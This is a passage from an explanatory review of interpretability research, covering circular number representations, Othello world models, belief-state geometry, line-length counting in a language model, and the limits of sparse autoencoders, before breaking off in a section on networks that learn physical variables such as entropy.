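so the network is less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero.

Zhong and colleagues called this method the "pizza" and the original one the "clock". They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. This network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle but 91 per cent with three, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its scores depended much less on how far apart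 the inputs were.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each type and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. They started from the observation that a neuron in the first layer roughly computes a wave in a plus a wave in b. If both waves have the same offset φ, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb).

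The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The neurons contain only these two quantities, however many neurons there are, as in the pizza algorithm. In both downloaded networks, two combinations of activations did account for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure clock algorithm is possible but does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes that all these networks use one general method.

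The positions on circles have therefore held up better than any account of what a network does with them, much as measurements of latent heat outlasted the caloric theory. Zhong and colleagues found that the final scores of their two networks differed, but this difference need not come from different variables in the first layer.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. For numbers up to 99, they described the activations with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this combination of a straight line and circles a helix. In 27 + 58, adding 7 and 8 on the circle with period 10 gives the final digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 gives the rough size of the answer.

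To test this, they gave a model an addition problem, replaced the activations for its first number with the helix values for a different number, and measured how much the score for the new answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 8.3 with the real activations for the new number, 7.2 with the helix, 6.1 with the nine combinations of activations that vary most, and 3.1 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

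The helix did worse than the most variable combinations on whole-number division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0, so these models probably use more than the helix to represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step in which the angles add, so their evidence for the formula is weaker than their evidence for the helix, though the formula may be right.

More recent work gives further reasons for caution. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers that function differently. In models trained only on addition, how the text is split into pieces determines whether waves appear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where a circle of matching size might seem more natural. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using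 a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a model came to represent the remainders of numbers more clearly, but its accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits. So a variable can be useful over the range of the training data without giving the model a general rule.

### Mine and yours on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

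In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the moves of 20 million random legal games. The training data represented each move as a symbol for a square and included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top predicted move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not memorized games, they trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

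They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum of the activations got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the minimum of 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes that were themselves small neural networks got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. Their error rate on a random network was about 25 per cent, so they were not simply computing the board themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

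A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A weighted sum then had an error rate of 0.4 per cent at the best layer, whereas their weighted sums for the labels black and white were wrong about 25 per cent of the time.

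A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let x be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when x and t are equal. Suppose that some weighted sum

px + qt + r

is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two cases of a black disc are x = t = 1 and x = t = −1. Their scores are p + q + r and −p − q + r, which add up to 2r, so r must be positive. The two cases of a white disc give p − q + r and −p + q + r, which also add up to 2r, so r must be negative. No weights can satisfy both. A small neural network can compare x with t, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

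Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between "black" and "white" and "mine" and "yours", so the two sets of labels carry the same information. But "mine" and "yours" suit the task better because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which would be odd in a network organized around black and white.

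Both groups tested whether the network uses the board by changing one square in the activations and comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

| Intervention | Average errors per position | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, using the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
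| Remove a disc by adding an "empty" direction | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The nonlinear interventions had therefore already worked under the less convenient description. The new labels made intervening much simpler, because researchers could add one direction instead of repeatedly searching for activations that satisfied the probe.

After their success, Nanda and colleagues warned that which feature counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose that a network calculating gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses the square. One could even make any representation linear by defining a feature as whatever some direction measures. The labels "mine" and "yours" have independent support because they come from the rules of the game and correctly predicted the effects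 of interventions.

The board does not fully explain the network's moves, however. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Changing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network may have several ways of reaching an answer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a simpler, one-layer network that chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from its activations, but interventions indicated that it did not use the board to choose moves, whereas a four-layer network did.

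*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that they too learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for neurons that follow simple rules about the board, and *MetaOthello* (2026) applied the design to networks that learn more than one game.

### A shape that theory predicted

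In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what they should find before looking. They generated training data with *hidden Markov models*, simple machines that move at random between hidden states and output a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols cannot be sure which state the machine is in. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state and update it after every symbol. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

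One of the machines, called Mess3, has three states and prints A, B or C. For the symbol A its probabilities are

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Each entry is the chance that the machine prints A and moves to the new state. Suppose that all three states are equally likely at first and the machine prints A. The chance of printing A and ending in state 1 is

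⅓ × (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425) = 0.2833.

For states 2 and 3 it is 0.025 each. The three chances add up to 0.3333, the total probability of seeing A. Dividing each chance by this total gives the new belief state: 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075.

If the next symbol is also A, the same calculation gives 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013. If it is B, the belief becomes 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. Seeing B first and then A would give 0.593, 0.355 and 0.052, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols.

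Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Sequences of two symbols produce copies within those copies, and longer sequences produce still smaller ones, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. Its activations at each layer were lists of 64 numbers. They fitted weighted sums of the final activations to the correct belief states, and the results reproduced the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training. Weights fitted on 20 per cent of the data also reproduced it on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle,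 so the method could not produce the fractal from just any activations.

The picture is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. For Mess3, the probability that the next symbol is A is

0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1),

and B and C have matching formulas. Anyone who knows the correct next-symbol probabilities can therefore recover the whole belief state with a weighted sum. A network that kept track of nothing except the next symbol could show much the same fractal.

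A second machine provided a better test. It repeatedly prints two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Theory implies that a good predictor must distinguish these states, because the differences between them may affect later predictions. Shai and colleagues compared distances between belief states with distances in the network. The true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, while the next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. However, the belief states could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer.

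The theory did not guarantee this result, because it shows which distinctions a perfect predictor needs but not that a weighted sum of the predictor's activations will reveal them. Someone had built a transformer by hand that predicts the second machine's output perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses its belief states to make updates, so their evidence is less complete than the evidence from Othello.

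The two cases are related, though. The position on an Othello board determines which moves can follow, so the board is the belief state for that game. Shai and colleagues' theory therefore gives a reason why a network trained on moves would represent the board.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that moves information within the triangle of beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) deals with data that have several parts. Two independent machines with three states each have nine joint states. A belief about the joint states generally takes eight numbers to describe, but two separate beliefs, one about each machine, take only four. A network that keeps these beliefs separate has two variables, and a single joint description would hide that division.

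The original experiments used machines with at most five states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave sequences from this kind of machine to ordinary language models that had not been trained on them. In Qwen3.5-9B, linear probes recovered the belief states of several machines much better than they recovered random or shuffled targets. For every machine except Mess3, the probes also recovered the belief states better from the activations than from the true next-symbol probabilities.

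### Counting characters on a curve

A language model can't see when a line of text is nearly full, because it receives text as a series of *tokens*, words or pieces of words with no visible length. Claude 3.5 Haiku still learned to break lines in the right places, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025).

In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum" does not. To predict the line break, the model needs the number of characters so far in the current line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word.

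Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and interventions. They later realized that they had been looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made progress only after examining features from a dictionary learned with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features responded to overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, which suggested that they were pieces of one continuous curve.

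The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between these averages, which lay in order of count along a twisting curve within those dimensions. A linear probe had already accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, so someone who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

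The curve matters because of how attention works. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their activations and adding up the products. If count and width were each a single number, the comparison would give their product. A count of 40 on a 50-character line and a count of 20 on a 100-character line would both give 2,000, although one line is nearly full and the other is mostly empty. If they are angles u and v on a circle, the comparison gives

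cos u cos v + sin u sin v = cos(u − v),

which depends only on the difference. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but certain attention heads use it in a similar way. They rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and therefore respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can tell them apart.

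Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The account also led to a new prediction. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark where counting might need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They tried 180 character pairs. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of those that seriously disrupted the prediction were related to code or separators.

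### Basis, viewpoint or theory

Researchers arrived at the waves, the Othello labels and the belief states through different kinds of reasoning, so some could have misled them more easily than others.

We can use a Fourier transform without guessing what a network represents. But it can describe anything, so it is informative only when a few waves account for nearly all of what it describes. We can expect this in modular addition because adding 1 to an input turns every circle by a fixed angle, whatever the input is. Othello has no such symmetry between its squares, so we shouldn't expect waves to give a simple description of its board.

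Changing the labels from "black" to "mine" took no new mathematics, but no procedure would reliably have led to it. Researchers who try many labels may also find one that fits by luck. Nanda and colleagues guarded against this by testing their probes on new games and by using the directions to change the network's moves.

Belief states left researchers the least room for adjustment, because theory fixed the position of every point in advance and researchers fitted only the weighted sums. Entropy also needed a theory before anyone could calculate it from measurements of heat and temperature. But Mess3 shows that a detailed prediction can come true for a simpler reason than the theory gives. The method also requires knowing the rules that generated the data, which nobody can write down for ordinary text.

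In each of these experiments, a short program could compute the correct value of the variable (a remainder, a board, a belief or a character count). The researchers could therefore label thousands of examples and check their descriptions against them. Only the form the variables took inside the networks was unfamiliar. The line-length study came closest to working without the right labels, and the researchers needed the dictionary features to discover what they should have been measuring.

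## Sparse autoencoder features: model variables or products of the method

Nobody has a list of the variables that a large language model uses, so researchers usually can't check their descriptions against known answers. The sparse autoencoder is the most popular way to look for variables without labels, and a close relative of it led researchers to the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of candidates from a single layer, many of which people can describe in a few words. But it would produce a long list whatever the network contained, so the list alone can't show that the network uses anything on it.

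### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers record the activations of one layer while the model processes a large amount of text. They then train the autoencoder to take each list of activations apart and rebuild it.

1. The *encoder* calculates a value for each entry in a dictionary. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero.
2. The *decoder* multiplies each entry's value by a direction that belongs to that entry, and adds up the results to rebuild the activations.

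The entries are called *latents*, which distinguishes them from the features that the network itself may represent. A typical dictionary has 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents' values),

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The first term is the squared error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the values to zero. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values. Another common version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input.

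The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what the penalty does. The features had the arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activations (1, 0) meant that only the first was present. A decoder with these arrows can rebuild (1, 0) exactly from the values 1, 0, 0, but also from 2, 1, 1 or 3, 2, 2, because the three arrows add up to zero. The values in these codes add up to 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty selects the first code, which is the correct one.

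Researchers expected the same thing in real networks. If activations are sums of a few features from a large set, a dictionary with the wrong directions should need more latents to rebuild the activations. They also had a precedent from the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes to explain what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

However, a sparse autoencoder can have a low loss without being informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly using a single latent, but nobody would learn anything from it.

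### Evidence that latents can match real features

In simulations, researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

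Three other popular designs recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation. This was a hard test, since 20 overlapping features had to share 100 dimensions. But the results show that the method can recover features, and that we can't tell whether it has from how well it reconstructs the activations.

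In real models, the main evidence comes from interventions. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for transit infrastructure. The model had been advising a user to walk to a nearby grocery store. When the researchers held the latent at five times its highest normal value, the model advised walking "across the bridge" (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). In another experiment, raising a latent labelled "neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. Such results show that a direction affects the output roughly as its label suggests. They are weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary values, because the model does not normally produce values so high.

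Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used a different kind of intervention in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Some latents are active on a large share of all text, which looks like a failure of a method designed to produce sparse ones. The team found that these dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. When they removed the part of the activations that these latents described and trained new autoencoders on what remained, the new dictionaries were far less likely to develop dense latents. This suggests that the training procedure alone does not cause them.

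### When the penalty rewards a mixture

Larger dictionaries often divide a latent into several narrower ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. One small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, like replacing "tree" with "oak", "ash" and "pine".

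Larger dictionaries can also combine things that are separate in the network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary of six latents describes a blue square with two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination and describe the blue square with one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that colour and shape vary separately.

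In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, another language model picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

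The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, which means that much of the large dictionary may not consist of combinations of this kind. It also has its own sparsity constraint, so the parts it finds may be no more basic than the features they make up. A real variable can also have parts, as the history of the gene shows.

Leask and colleagues also found that small dictionaries leave out information. They took latents from a dictionary of 1,536 and added them one by one to a dictionary of 768. Adding a latent that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, such as one for the phrase "make sure", usually improved its reconstructions. No size they tried gave a set of latents that was both complete and free of combinations, so they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

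*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem because the labels can hide it. It occurs when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). A straightforward dictionary uses those two directions. An absorbing dictionary keeps the first but replaces the second with the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and its encoder switches the first latent off whenever the word is "short".

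| Word | Activations | Values in the straightforward dictionary | Values in the absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly. If "short" makes up 5 per cent of a text and other S-words 20 per cent, the average sum of the values is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the straightforward dictionary and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 for the absorbing one. Training therefore favours absorption. The first latent now fires on every S-word except "short", but anyone who looked at examples would label it "starts with S". The second mixes the word "short" with its first letter, so removing it would remove both.

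*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this result and found the same effect in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activated a different latent. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the first's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction.

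Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set the second latent to zero. This greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe before setting the latent to zero, there was almost no effect. The model was therefore using a direction for "starts with S" that a probe could find, and the dictionary had divided that direction between latents. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested.

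### Different starting numbers, different dictionaries

Training an autoencoder begins from random weights. If the method finds a network's own variables, the starting weights should make little difference.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the overall match as close as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

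Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Someone with only one dictionary would have no reason to suspect that such a latent was missing from the others.

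The overlap depended on the method. It rose with longer training, fell as dictionaries grew, and was higher for autoencoders with the penalty on the sum of values than for TopK ones. TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' simulations, so no design was best on both tests.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. The team trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the team used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

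Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents being active less often. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Unstable latents were also more likely to concern the surface of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of the unstable latents and 11 per cent of the stable ones.

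Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. Two people can likewise describe every point on a map with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other using the diagonals. Psychologists faced the same choice of axes with Thurstone's primary abilities. Curved representations make the choice harder, because a smooth curve has no natural point where one latent's range should end and the next should begin.

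This explains some of the disagreement between runs, but it doesn't show which directions the network uses. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

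In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case where a method finds an explanation in a system that has nothing to explain. In its simplest example, the language model BERT has random weights, so it has learned nothing. After it processed 300 film reviews, several combinations of its activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was favourable. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these correlations. Cases are harder when a result is much better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

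In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other examples had activated the latent. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They fell to chance only when the researchers represented each word with a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

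One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A network with random weights still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "bridge" even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

But the latents in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider variety of words in the later layers. Anthropic also reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, and it is hard to see how random weights could produce those. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a model variable if the latent responds to one word, and better evidence if it responds to inputs with no surface similarity.

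Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights instead. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting directions at 0.8 or more. They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on ordinary language models.

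| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are very close, so scoring well on the usual tests isn't enough to show that a new autoencoder works. The third baseline is less random than it sounds, though, because its latents could still have learned quite a lot. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

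Comparisons with random networks don't have to take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests about 20 randomized versions of the network. If the real network were no better than the random ones, it would rank first of the 21 only about 5 per cent of the time. Passing this test isn't enough to establish an explanation, however, because several incompatible explanations may all pass.

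### Latents that follow a property without controlling it

If a latent is active exactly when a property is present, it is natural to suppose that the network uses the latent to track that property. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, arithmetic operators come before the numbers they apply to, as in "plus 3 5", so after "plus 3" exactly one more expression is needed. They found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

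If the network used this latent to decide when to stop, changing it should have made the network stop too early or too late. Menon and colleagues held it at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum. Four unfinished sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network generated exactly that many every time. In a second language, a simple version of English, another latent was active only on adjectives. Setting it to ten different values had no visible effect on the mix of words or the grammar.

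The network must still be able to work out how many expressions are missing, because almost everything it wrote was valid. Other latents may have carried the same information, or the next layer may have counted again from the earlier symbols. The experiment shows only that changing this latent does not change the count. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result for modular addition. Three to five latents out of several hundred varied with properties of the task, such as the number of markers in the input, but removing them had a negligible effect once training was well under way.

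A latent can also control more than the concept it appears to represent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, then trained several kinds of autoencoder on two language models' activations for those sentences. The latents looked well separated when judged by correlation, because most predicted only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over about ten latents.

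Interventions gave a different result. Mueller and colleagues took the best latent for each concept, raised it to five times its maximum and measured the effect on all the concepts. They then divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the unrelated ones. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.31 for autoencoders with the standard penalty, and between 0.45 and 0.84 for TopK. The total covers several unrelated concepts, so each may have changed less than the intended one. Raising the latent so far may also have caused some of the unrelated changes, but a latent that controlled only tense would have left sentiment almost unchanged.

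Raising two latents together produced the sum of their separate effects, so the latents did not interfere with each other. Each still affected several concepts, so two latents can be independent of each other without either being a single variable.

Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's kind of steering with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They succeeded in basic cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes. They concluded that the method produces convincing demonstrations in selected cases but is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

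### Changing the method

Many defenders accept much of this criticism and value autoencoders as a source of hypotheses. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and the researchers who found the character-counting curve used one that way.

Others have changed what the autoencoder is trained to do. Menon and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards latents for affecting the network's output. This often produced latents that controlled the output, though so far only in their artificial languages. Another variant is trained on the differences between pairs of inputs in which some concepts change. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, it could identify concepts even when they always occurred together in the training data, as theory had predicted. But its latents were no more selective under intervention than TopK's, with averages between 0.29 and 0.50.

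Several newer designs are meant to make separate training runs produce more similar features. Some tie each direction to examples in the data, and others are trained on text that the model wrote itself. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

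Agreement between runs, though, can't reveal an error that all of them share, and Regnault's test of thermometers had the same limit. Absorption could be such an error, since it comes from the sparsity penalty rather than the random starting weights. Every run could learn a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on the word "short".

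## Variables found by machines that people could not name at first

A latent that nobody can describe may be an artefact of the autoencoder, or it may represent something people have no concept of yet, as a latent for entropy would have before Clausius. Researchers have looked for such variables in videos of moving objects, simulated gases, chess and medical scans.

### Counting the variables in a video

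Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to work out from video alone how many variables describe a moving system. They used videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, one for each of three colours at 128 × 128 points. Yet two numbers fully describe a swinging pendulum: the angle of its arm and how fast that angle is changing.

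The team trained a network to compress two successive frames into a shorter list of numbers and to predict the next two frames from that list. The list was still much longer than necessary, so they estimated the number of variables from the way the lists for different moments were spread out. If the lists lie along a curve, doubling the distance from one of them roughly doubles the number of others within reach. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. If 10 neighbours become 160, for example, then

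d = ln(160/10) ÷ ln 2 = 4.

The method correctly gave four variables for a double pendulum, in which one rigid arm hangs from the end of another, and six for an elastic version. However, the team had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method relied on some knowledge of mechanics. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) lists three variables for the swirling flow behind a cylinder, a number this rounding could not produce.

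A second network then compressed each list to the estimated number of variables, which was four for the double pendulum. These four variables predicted a single step less accurately than the longer lists did. But when the researchers fed each prediction back in as the next input, predictions from the longer lists soon turned into blurs or an empty background, while those from the four variables continued to show a recognisable pendulum.

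The four variables were harder to identify. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to calculate familiar quantities from them. Its errors were about 10 degrees for the angle of each arm, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for their turning speeds. The variables therefore contained much of the familiar information, but none had to be an angle or a speed. When Columbia University announced the work in 2022, it reported that two of the variables loosely matched the angles of the arms and that the team could not identify the other two.

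The two unidentified variables are weak evidence of unknown physics, because people can describe the same system with many different sets of variables, and these two could be scrambled versions of familiar ones. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* reports that variables learned without further constraints give a highly disorganized picture of a system. Requiring the variables to change smoothly gives a more coherent picture, but many different sets would still meet that requirement.

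### An entropy learned from pictures of a gas

Entropy is less arbitrary, since Lieb and Yngvason proved that it is unique apart from its unit and zero point. Kuroyanagi and Yuge used Lieb and Yngvason's axioms to check whether a network had learned entropy. They simulated 500 to 2,000 particles in a flat, insulated box, with a piston that repeatedly squeezed the gas to half its area and let it expand again. The network received two five-frame clips from the same run and had to pick the later one. The training data included clips with their frames reversed, so the network could not rely on the order of frames within a clip.

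The network turns each clip into a single number and picks the clip with the higher number as the later one. It chose correctly for 95 per cent of the pairs from runs it had not seen. Energy alone would not have been enough to identify the later clip, which often shows a gas with less energy. Slowly squeezing such a gas to half its area roughly doubles its energy, and slowly expanding it back reverses the change.

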